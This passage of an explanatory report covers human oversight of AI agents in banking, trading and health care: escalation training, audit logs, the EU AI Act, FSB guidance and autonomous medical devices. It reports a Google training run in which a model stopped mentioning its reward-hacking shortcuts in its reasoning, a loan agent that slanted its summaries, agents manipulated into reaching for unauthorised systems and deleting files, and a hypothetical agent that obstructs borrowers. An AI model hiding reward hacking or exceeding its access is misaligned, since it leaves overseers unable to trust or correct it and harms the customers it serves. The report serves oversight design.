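The officer also needs information that did not come from the agent. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, the officer can judge whether the summary supports the refusal but not whether the summary is accurate. In the loan experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, the summary was slanted. The bank could first show the officer the payslips and account data, ask for a provisional decision, and then reveal the agent's decision. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for refusals and a random sample of other decisions.

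Incentives are easy to overlook because they come from the bank's management, not from the software. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of closed cases can agree with the agent in one click, but disagreeing means writing an explanation and keeping the case open. If the officer wrongly disagrees, they have caused a delay, and if they wrongly agree, some of the blame falls on the machine. A sensible officer will therefore agree too often. Requiring a short reason for either choice would make the effort more equal, and crediting officers for the errors they catch would also help. A target for the number of overrides would be a mistake, since officers could meet it by overruling correct decisions.

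### Training an agent to escalate

If officers have time for only some cases, it matters which ones the agent hands over. Escalation recall is the share of cases needing a person that the agent hands over, and precision is the share of handed-over cases that needed one. Both measures are needed, because an agent that hands over every case has perfect recall but saves no labour. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 daily cases need an officer. An agent with 67% recall and 67% precision hands over 100 cases, of which 67 need an officer and 33 do not. It also decides 33 cases itself that it should have handed over.

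Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, proposes to train this choice directly. The system, REGLLM, answers questions about the rulebook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The agent can search the rules, cite a provision, answer or escalate, and every practice question carries a label stating whether the agent should escalate it. A program can then score the decision to act or defer as easily as it scores a sum. The reward for a trajectory is

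$$w_1 V + w_2 Q - \lambda B$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights, $B$ is 1 if the agent broke a fixed rule and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for breaking one. $V$ is the average of four scores that need no human judge during training: whether the cited provisions exist, whether the answer overlaps with them in wording, whether it follows the required format, and whether the agent escalated when it should have. $Q$ is an AI judge's rating of how well the agent followed principles such as fair treatment and acknowledging uncertainty.

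Under these weights, an agent that answers a question it should have handed over can still earn three-quarters of $V$ if its answer is well cited, well grounded and well formatted. Unless the judge or the penalty reduces the reward further, the agent loses little for the wrong decision, and the earlier arithmetic on rewards showed how small losses for mistakes teach an agent to act alone.

REGLLM also includes a runtime supervisor, an enforcement layer that works by fixed rules. It blocks any answer without a citation and escalates the question instead. It also escalates when a question appears to lie outside the agent's competence. Sarkar first tested this supervisor on 12 questions, using a simple rule-based program in place of a trained model:

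| Measure | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation recall | 0 | 0.67 |
| Escalation precision | 0 | 0.67 |
| Unsafe actions | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Task success | 0.08 | 0.25 |

These figures show the effect of fixed rules on a weak program that never learned anything, so they are not evidence that training works. They also come from only 12 questions. Sarkar set a quarter of them, or three, to need escalation, so a recall of 0.67 means that two of the three were escalated. With so small a sample, the true recall could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The number of questions with unsafe actions fell from four to one.

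The tests of training had worse results. Sarkar trained a model with 3 billion weights on pairs of better and worse responses and ran the evaluation twice, on eight questions each time. Before the extra training, the model's escalation recall was 1.0 in one run and 0.5 in the other, although the model, questions and settings were the same. Only about two of the eight questions needed escalation, so a single question probably accounts for the whole difference. Training for better answers then appeared to halve recall in one run and double it in the other. Training aimed at escalation had no measurable effect. The supervisor did not intervene in either run, because the model cited some provision whenever it answered and rarely reached a final answer on the questions it should have escalated.

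Sarkar presents this instability as the main finding and warns that, with samples and training runs of this size, nobody can reliably distinguish the effect of training from the effects of chance and hardware differences. The warning applies beyond REGLLM, since a bank's pilot project may be no larger. A tester would need roughly 290 cases that call for escalation for each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 70% to 80%. If a quarter of all cases call for escalation, that means nearly 1,200 test cases per version.

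Accurate labels for which cases need escalation may be harder to obtain than a large sample. Sarkar generated the questions that need escalation from five templates, such as requests for a legal opinion or a guarantee, and no compliance professional reviewed them. Real hardship cases are less obvious, and two experienced officers may disagree about which ones the agent should escalate. A bank might try to derive labels from its own records by marking a case for escalation whenever an officer changed the agent's proposal. But if officers approved proposals without reading them, few cases would be marked, and an agent trained on those labels would rarely escalate.

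REGLLM therefore supplies a design for training escalation in regulated work, and so far no evidence that the design succeeds.

### What an audit trail must hold

An audit trail is a record that lets an outsider reconstruct a decision, whereas an explanation gives the reasons for it. A bank can have either without the other. A log may prove that the agent refused a borrower at 14:32 after reading two of three payslips, but not record why. The agent may also write a persuasive letter about affordability that omits that it never opened the third payslip.

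For the hardship agent, a usable trail would contain at least the following:

| Entry | What an auditor can establish with it |
|---|---|
| Case, time and order of each step | What happened, and what came first |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and its tools | Which system made the decision |
| The exact data returned to the agent | What the agent could have known |
| Each proposed action, with amount and recipient | What the agent tried to do |
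| The enforcement layer's result and the rule applied | Whether a limit held |
| The approver's name, screen, decision and time taken | Who had authority, and what that person saw |
| Confirmation from the payment or letter system | Whether the action took effect |

The bank has to store the data as they were when the agent acted, because a borrower's balance will have changed by the time anybody investigates. It also has to store the agent's actual outputs, since the agent may act differently if it is rerun on the same file. The bank should record blocked attempts too, because it would want to know that an agent had tried 40 times to exceed the refund limit, even though the attempts caused no loss.

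Software outside the agent should write the log, and the agent should have no tool that can alter it. Sarkar's supervisor works this way. It records every step and intervention in a log that permits no deletions, along with the principle that triggered each intervention. An auditor can then count how often each principle triggered an intervention without reading individual cases.

### Complete logs that nobody can read

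At 40 steps a case, the agent produces 40,000 entries a day, or about ten million in a year of 250 working days. If each entry includes 500 words of documents and reasoning, the record of one case is 20,000 words long. An auditor reading 250 words a minute would need 80 minutes to read it, whereas an officer could have done the whole case in an hour.

Length is only part of what makes a log difficult to review. The important fact may be a relation between two distant entries, such as an income figure at step 4 that differs from the one in the letter at step 37. It may also be an omission, such as the payslip the agent never opened. A bias like the one in the loan experiment cannot be detected from any single case.

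An AI model can summarise the log to save time, but the auditor then has to trust a second AI model, and the AI judges that Rahman and colleagues tested became less accurate as runs got longer. If the log has structured fields, ordinary software can do much of the work more dependably. It can list every figure in a letter beside its source, flag documents on file that the agent never opened, and compare refusal rates between groups of borrowers. The auditor then reads in full the cases that look odd and a random sample of the rest.

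Auditing is easier when an agent can take only a few kinds of action. If the agent has eight typed actions, a program can check a full year's log for a forbidden combination, such as the same agent entering and confirming a schedule. An agent that can run arbitrary code is harder to audit, because a single log entry may contain a program that the auditor has to understand before knowing what the agent did.

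### Written reasoning as evidence

Most current agents write out reasoning before they act, but that text may not supply the explanation missing from the log. The same training shapes both the text and the actions. If training rewards or punishes what the model writes, the writing can change while the conduct continues.

This happened by accident at Google. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, also reached the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent,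 while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. Someone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and was not used for any production model, so the percentages may not apply to the agents that banks buy. They are consistent with the loan experiment, in which an agent did not name nationality but kept using it.

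An agent's reasoning still has some value as evidence. If a hardship agent writes that it will refuse because the deadline is near, the bank has found a problem, but it learns much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious. Even at the start of Google's run, a perfect reader of the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine, and by the end more than one in three. Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which helps preserve whatever value the text has. A bank that trains an agent further should do the same, and a bank that buys one can ask the developer whether training ever scored the reasoning.

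When a borrower disputes a refusal, what the agent read and did is stronger evidence than the reasons it stated. The bank can also recompute the borrower's disposable income from the stored data. If the result does not support the refusal, the agent's stated reasons cannot justify it. If the result does support it, an officer can write an explanation the bank can defend.

### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

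The AI Act legally requires some of this for high-risk systems. Annex III lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so an EU bank's hardship agent might be covered if it evaluates whether borrowers can afford their loans.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation in use. The Article specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the log must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A bank could therefore meet the logging requirement and still lack the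 fields that an auditor of hardship cases would need.

The firm that uses the system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, though other laws may require longer. Six months would be far too short for an error like Wells Fargo's, which lasted eight years. If the bank had kept its logs for only six months, it would have deleted the records of most of the people it had to compensate.

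Article 14 deals with human oversight. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must supply the system in such a form that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Article names;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
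- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. The Article does not require a person to approve each action. It requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, and it allows exceptions even there. A bank can therefore use any of the four forms of oversight, but it has to justify its choice. The words "safe state" matter for an agent because stopping it partway through a case may leave a borrower with a letter promising a new schedule that was never entered in the bank's system. The agent's designers have to decide in advance which unfinished actions to complete, which to cancel and who takes over.

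*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises how the Act divides responsibility. The Act obliges developers to make awareness of the bias possible, but the paper argues that a focus on developers does not adequately address other causes, which include the design of the work and the setting in which people do it. The criticism applies to the officer with a bonus for closed cases, who may know all about automation bias and still have four minutes for each refusal. The user's duty to provide competence, training, authority and support partly answers the criticism, but only if regulators read "support" to include time.

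None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The old and new dates, which *Digital Omnibus on AI* sets side by side, are:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as creditworthiness | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

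Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Firms that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the law, but for now a bank has to work out for itself what logging and oversight are adequate.

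Under the amended transitional rule, a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A private bank that installs its hardship agent in November 2027 could therefore remain outside these duties for years, until it significantly changes the system's design. The bank would have to work out whether replacing the model with a more capable one counts as such a change.

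## Finance: how regulators and firms limit agents

Supervisors are still working out what to require of AI agents, but securities regulators have imposed binding limits on automated trading for more than a decade. Those limits date from when trading programs followed rules that people had written. They apply equally to programs that learned their behaviour, because the limits govern the orders a program sends.

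### Knight Capital and the rules for automated trading

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes through an error in its order router, the program that passed customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an order of October 2013:

1. Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.
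2. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When orders arrived with this setting, the eighth server ran the old function.
3. The old function sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005, so the function did not stop.
4. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.
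5. Staff who were looking for the fault removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to run the old function too.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it did not own.

Human monitoring failed at several points. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the router made about 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to approve. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where unexplained positions collected, but no software enforced it. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a program that blocked new orders at the limit would have stopped the router almost at once, without having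 to detect the fault.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million under its market access rule, adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, or if its price or size is clearly wrong. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since 2018, is more detailed. Most of these controls have a counterpart for the bank's hardship agent:

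| Trading control | Required in | Counterpart for the hardship agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the price and size of each order | US and EU | A cap on each refund |
| Limits on total exposure | US and EU | A cap on the day's refunds |
| Limit on the number of messages sent to an exchange | EU | A cap on letters sent per hour |
| Shutdown after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person restarts the system | EU | An autonomy limit |
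| Kill function that cancels all unexecuted orders | EU | Withdrawal of every letter still in the outbox |

The shutdown after repeated executions is close to the autonomy limit that Osogami proposes for AI agents. The main difference is that a trading firm sets its own limit, whereas Osogami would have a regulator review the evidence before permitting a longer run.

All these controls work the same way whether an order comes from a person, a fixed program or an agent with extensive long-horizon training, so a broker can switch to a more capable trading program and keep the same ceiling on its exposure. But the controls check the size, price and number of orders, not their purpose. A program can mislead other traders by placing orders only to cancel them, even when each order is within every limit. Pricing programs can also learn to keep prices high without breaking any limit.

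### The Financial Stability Board's draft

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) draft of June 2026 covers agents in every kind of financial work. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them, and the FSB considers it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as their use grows. Knight's experience supports that doubt. The FSB suggests that another AI system may have to help, but this would be a weak substitute for human monitoring on its own, because the AI judges in Rahman and colleagues' tests often failed to find an agent's first mistake.

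The FSB therefore also lists limits that a firm can fix in advance. The right-hand column below classifies them by whether they narrow the agent's action scope or lower its autonomy:

| Measure in the draft | Applied to the hardship agent | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited actions | The agent may never change its own refund limit | Scope |
| Least privilege: only the access that a task needs, for sub-agents too | A sub-agent that reads payslips cannot open other customers' accounts | Scope |
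| Limited contact with outside systems until the firm is confident it is safe | The agent cannot exchange messages with a debt charity's agent | Scope |
| No direct access to payment systems | The agent prepares a refund and an officer releases it | Both |
| Approval for high-risk actions and for steps beyond the agent's original scope | An officer signs every refusal | Autonomy |
| Approval by one or two people for transactions above a set value | Two officers sign any refund over 1,000 dollars | Autonomy |
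| Triggers for changing the form of oversight | Officers approve every new schedule again if the error rate rises | Autonomy |

Value thresholds protect the bank's money better than they protect borrowers. A letter refusing a loan moves no money, so a dollar threshold won't stop an agent from sending it. The threshold has to be supplemented by classifying refusals as high-risk, and the draft leaves that choice to the bank.

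The effectiveness of dual authorisation also depends on whether the two people check independently. Suppose each officer misses 20% of wrong payments. If they check independently, both miss only 4%. If the second officer signs because the first has signed, the pair still misses about 20%. Using a second AI agent as a signatory would raise the same problem, especially if both agents run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

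The FSB recommends that firms look for this kind of failure by investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. An officer who approves everything may be careless or may be supervising a very good agent. Mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the agent's own would help the bank tell the difference.

The draft also recommends monitoring which tools and data an agent uses. An agent that opens more customer records than its task requires may be going beyond its intended role, even if its permissions allow every query. Such monitoring would detect the hardship agent's habit of reading unrelated accounts. Software can check every case because the check needs only the query log and a list of the borrower's accounts.

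### The final guidance

The FSB published its final text on 15 October 2026. It strengthened the recommendations on agents after feedback on the draft, The Express Tribune reports. The FSB now recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that they oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. It dropped the advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

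A risk-based trigger can cover refusal letters, which a value threshold misses, as long as the bank counts harm to the customer as a risk. If the bank considers only its own losses, an agent will need a signature to refund 300 dollars but not to send a refusal that could leave someone without a home.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) summarises the final report. Four of its 12 practices cover firm-wide governance, and eight cover managing AI from selection to use. In one case study, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. This supports the advice on least privilege, since a manipulated agent cannot delete files if its account lacks permission to do so. It also supports testing before release, because the insurer found the weakness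 before it could harm customers.

The final practices are still voluntary, but they may affect what banks have to do. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a commentary on the draft, the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors because they bring together expectations already emerging among major regulators. Skadden advises firms to compare their governance with the FSB's list and keep a central inventory of their AI systems.

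Another law firm, Orrick (2026), notes that the FSB did not develop the draft's practices to address risks from frontier AI models, the most capable ones available, although some of the practices would help. Those models are also the most likely to have had extensive long-horizon training. A bank that runs its hardship agent on a frontier model can use the FSB's list as a minimum, but the list may not cover everything the model could do.

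### How detailed should the rules be?

The industry mostly accepted the FSB's approach but objected to the prospect of detailed rules. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, responded to the draft in July. GFMA (2026) wanted the text to remain based on principles, without supervisors turning the practices or case studies into prescriptive requirements. JPMorgan Chase told the FSB that it strongly agreed with practices that focus on outcomes and are proportionate to an AI system's use and impact.

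This position makes sense because a rule that every agent must stop after ten steps would be too loose for an agent that sends refusals and too strict for one that only reads accounts. Case studies are also a poor basis for rules, since each describes what suited one firm. If supervisors expected every bank to copy the most cautious example, smaller banks might give up useful agents that posed little risk.

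The firms that make this argument would also bear the cost of stricter rules. Knight shows what can go wrong when a firm has a sensible position limit but no software to enforce it. The market access rule is a reasonable compromise because it requires an automatic check before each order but lets the broker set most of the thresholds. Supervisors could similarly require every agent that moves money to have a total limit enforced outside the model, and let each bank choose and justify the amount.

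### Supervisors in the UK and the US

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK. In November 2026, four months after its Mills Review of AI in retail finance, it published its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. The paper addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Including technology providers matters because a bank usually can't find out how its supplier trained a model.

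UK firms also have binding duties that apply to an agent's work without mentioning agents. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and must not put unreasonable barriers in their way. The hardship agent that asked for eleven documents until borrowers gave up could well put the bank in breach of the Duty, even though it would break no refund limit and might never trigger an approval. Such a duty covers harms that nobody listed in advance, but it helps only once someone notices how the borrowers fared.

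In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a guide for its examiners in the same month. The guide tells examiners what to look at when they visit a bank, whereas the FCA tells firms directly what it expects of them. Banks prepare for the questions they expect from examiners, so the guide can change their behaviour without creating a new legal duty. Under a rule the OCC adopted in 2021, supervisory guidance does not have the force of law. A bank that ignored the advice on agents would therefore face regulatory action only if its conduct was also unsafe or broke some other rule.

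### An agent that proposes fraud rules

One case study in the FSB draft shows how a bank can use a capable agent while giving it very little direct power. A large international bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day, including card payments and activity in its digital banking channels. In three months, its own staff built an agent to look for new kinds of fraud in these data. The agent works continuously, assessing how serious suspicious patterns are, analysing their context and writing detection rules to intercept similar cases. No new rule takes effect until the bank's fraud analysts have reviewed and approved it.

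According to the FSB, the agent has helped to write or revise three-quarters of the bank's rules against card fraud. The bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier. The drop is limited evidence of the agent's effect, because fraud varies from year to year and the bank may have improved other defences at the same time. The case study also omits the share of proposed rules that analysts rejected and the number of legitimate payments that the approved rules blocked.

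Even so, the design copes well with long searches, which defeat most human review. The agent may take hundreds of steps to find a pattern, but the analysts only have to judge the resulting rule, which is much shorter than the record of those steps. They can also run the rule on last month's payments to see how many frauds it would have caught and how many honest customers it would have stopped. The bank thus benefits from the agent's ability to search for a long time on its own, which long-horizon training aims to improve, without letting it block any payment on its own authority.

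However, each approval has large consequences. At a bank that processes five million payments a day, a rule that wrongly stops one honest payment in a thousand would stop 5,000 payments daily. An analyst should therefore spend far longer reviewing a rule than a single suspicious payment. The bank can withdraw a bad rule quickly, but some customers will already have had their cards declined.

The hardship agent could similarly study thousands of old cases and propose changes to the bank's affordability rules, rather than decide cases itself. Those proposals would be harder to test, because a bank learns fairly soon whether a payment was fraudulent but may take years to learn whether a repayment plan kept a family in its home. The bank also never sees what would have happened to borrowers it refused.

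### Restrictions in other firms

Other firms in the FSB draft also use AI to prepare work that staff then decide on. A medium-sized regional bank uses an assistant to draft credit proposals for small businesses, which cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. A large insurer's system drafts preliminary assessments for its underwriters in about 45 seconds, in a process that receives about 4,000 requests a month. Banks in general remain more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions in customer-facing work, partly because they find its output hard to explain.

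Staff who make the final decision still need to check the assistant's draft. The regional bank's assistant extracted financial data with "over 80% accuracy". If the bank measured this by individual figures, nearly one in five could be wrong, and a credit officer who trusted the draft could approve loans based on them. The assistant matched manual reviewers at spotting inconsistencies and possible fraud in every test case, so it may be better at noticing problems than at extracting figures.

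Some firms restrict their staff instead of the software, allowing them to use only specified AI tools on prescribed platforms. This keeps employees from connecting an unapproved agent to the firm's systems. The FSB also suggests that a board could prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business.

These examples come from firms that had something good to report, so they show what careful firms do but not how common such care is. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a Wolters Kluwer survey which found that 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting failures. The 72% may include banks that have a working kill switch but no reporting protocol. The figure still suggests that many banks have not yet applied to AI what trading firms learned from Knight.

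### Trading agents without outside limits

The FSB found little evidence of generative AI trading fully autonomously, though firms were exploring agents that scan news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. Private investors have moved faster, and Wang and Saxena write that the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026. They also examined 15 academic designs for such agents. Developers copy these designs, and the most popular has over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

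None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. None combines a check on the source of a news item with confirmation from a second source. Seven of the designs have public code, and none of the seven enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (a cut-off on losses) outside the model. Two run code written by the model on the host computer without isolation. Four lack a component that their papers or documentation describe, and in one of these the missing component is the agent meant to manage risk.

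Wang and Saxena then tested what the missing controls might cost. They gave three language models a position in a stock and a fake headline, and all three sold everything. The models did the same when shown the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. Next, the researchers simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions as the models:

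| Simulated event | Result with 400 agents |
|---|---|
| One fake headline | The market crashed in every run |
| A crash the size of the one in May 2010, with no attacker | The fall deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% |

The trading pause that US exchanges apply when a large stock's price moves too sharply did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. Two agent-level controls worked better: an automatic freeze on orders that did not require the model's approval, and a hard loss limit outside the model. A combination that included either one removed both effects across 15 variations of the simulation.

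The crash happens because hundreds of agents read the same headline and sell within the same decision cycle, whereas the danger in Knight's case came from a single firm's exposure. Each agent sells shares that its investor owns, which is an ordinary order that a broker's capital threshold would not block. A broker with many such customers could add a limit on their combined sales, but it would not see the agents that trade through its competitors.

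None of the seven code releases in the study can send an order to a real exchange, so the missing controls partly reflect unfinished research software. Anyone who connected it to a broker would be subject to that broker's checks. The figure of 400 agents has no direct equivalent in a real market, where the effect would depend on how much stock the agents held compared with everyone else. The ratings of the 15 designs involve judgement, and when Wang and Saxena had a language model repeat the assessment, it disagreed with them on 53% of the individual ratings. The absence of a position limit in published code is a firmer finding, because other researchers can check it by reading the code.

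### Do any of these limits address training?

The trading controls and the FSB's specific limits on agents apply to the finished system. They restrict what it can do, or how far it can go before a person intervenes, regardless of the reward used to train it. This is partly deliberate, since the FSB and other standard-setters favour technology-neutral rules.

The FSB draft lists reward hacking among the reasons an agent might take wrong actions, and warns that some errors may appear only after the agent is in use. One of its practices covers the quality of training data, but an agent trained on accurate data can still learn to discourage borrowers if its reward is badly chosen. Limits on refunds and signatures would not have revealed the bias in MONA's loan experiment either, where each summary looked reasonable when read alone.

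Supervisors could address this without dictating how developers train their models. They could ask a bank to question its supplier about training and write the answers into the contract. If an answer were false, the bank would then at least have a claim against the supplier.

The same contract should cover updates. The FSB warns that suppliers may change a product's underlying model without adequate notice. If a supplier gives the hardship agent a new model after another round of long-horizon training, the refund cap still applies, but the bank's evidence about how the agent treats borrowers comes from the old model. The bank therefore needs the right to keep using the old version until it has tested the new one on its own cases.

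## Health care: devices and agents that act within fixed bounds

Health regulators already let some software treat or diagnose patients without a clinician approving each decision. In the best-established cases, the software controls one drug or answers one question, and its developers tested the finished product on patients first. The evidence for agents that would manage a whole illness is much weaker, though they might help the patients who now wait longest for care.

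### Insulin: one variable and 288 decisions a day

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over time, while too much can make a person unconscious within hours. An automated system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump, and a program sets the dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such system in 2016. A later one, Control-IQ, works as follows:

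1. Every five minutes, the sensor sends a reading and the program predicts the glucose level half an hour ahead.
2. The pump raises its background flow of insulin if the prediction is high, and reduces or stops it if the prediction is low.
3. If the prediction is above 180 milligrams per decilitre, the program can add a correction dose, at most once an hour and only 60% of the calculated amount.
4. If the readings stop for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to a background rate that the patient and doctor chose in advance.

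The patient still has to enter meals, but the program makes 288 decisions a day, or more than 100,000 a year, without anyone approving them. This is acceptable because doses are capped and each new reading shows the effect of earlier doses. If the glucose level falls too far, the pump can stop giving insulin and the patient can eat sugar.

In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019), 112 patients were given this system and 56 were given a sensor and pump without automatic control. The share of time patients spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the system and stayed at 59% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar. One patient using the system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too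 little insulin, after the insulin tubing failed. Dose limits cannot prevent that kind of accident because they depend on the insulin reaching the patient.

A controller can also learn about its user without gaining any new kind of action. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022) tested a system that starts with only the patient's body weight and adapts its doses from there. Patients describe a meal as usual-sized, larger or smaller than usual instead of counting carbohydrates. Over 13 weeks, a standard measure of average blood sugar fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the system and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Severe low blood sugar was more frequent with the system, at 17.7 events per 100 patient-years against 10.8. That difference could be due to chance, but a trial of 326 people over 13 weeks is too small to rule out a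 real increase.

### Retinopathy: one question and a referral

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and patients may notice nothing until their sight is failing. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes. If the photographs are clear enough, the software gives one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or test again in 12 months. It cannot prescribe or treat, and the authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

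Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) ran the trial behind this decision and reported it in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people at ten practices and fixed the software beforehand, along with the minimum results it had to exceed: 85% of diseased patients detected and 82.5% of healthy ones cleared. A specialist centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. For the 819 people with complete results, the comparison was:

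| Result from the software | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

The software detected 87% of patients with disease and cleared 90% of those without it. About 27% of its referrals were unnecessary, and each meant an extra appointment for the patient. The more harmful error is to send a diseased patient home for a year, and 25 of the 581 people the software cleared had the disease. A narrow scope makes that risk simple enough to measure in one trial, though it doesn't remove it.

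There is also evidence that an immediate answer helps. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an autonomous eye test during a clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an examination, compared with 22% in the second. Of the 25 patients the software flagged, 16 went on to see a specialist, but the other nine did not get the follow-up they needed. The trial measured attendance rather than eyesight.

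### Changing a device after authorisation

These trials tested one version of each product. A retrained model may do better on average and worse for some group of patients, which is the problem a bank faces when a supplier replaces the model behind its agent. In December 2022, the US Congress allowed the FDA to approve certain changes before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), asks for three things:

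- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. For example, the maker of a retinopathy test could plan to add a second type of camera once the software has matched specialist grading on a set number of eyes. Teaching the software to detect glaucoma would require a new application.

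Such plans suit narrow devices because their makers can list the possible changes and the right test for each. They suit a general agent less well because replacing its language model may alter how it questions patients, which symptoms it notices and when it escalates, and a manufacturer could not list all these changes in advance. The plan can still require the new model to pass a fixed set of tests, but passing them provides evidence only about what the tests cover.

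### The AI Clinician and treatment of a whole illness

Unlike insulin controllers and eye tests, the system in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) was designed to plan a course of treatment. It addressed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure sepsis causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too much of either can harm the patient, and the right amounts change as the illness develops.

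A language-model agent can fail thousands of practice tasks while it learns, but no hospital can let a program learn by making fatal mistakes. Komorowski and colleagues therefore used the records of decisions that doctors had already made:

1. They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a hospital in Boston and divided up to 72 hours of each into four-hour periods.
2. They grouped the patients' measurements, 48 variables in each period, into 750 states.
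3. They divided the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five ranges each, which gave 25 possible actions.
4. They set a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.
5. A program calculated the policy with the highest expected return, with a discount factor of 0.99.

They then tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions to other US hospitals. They estimated that its treatment had a higher value than the doctors', and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. On average, the policy recommended more vasopressors and less fluid than doctors gave.

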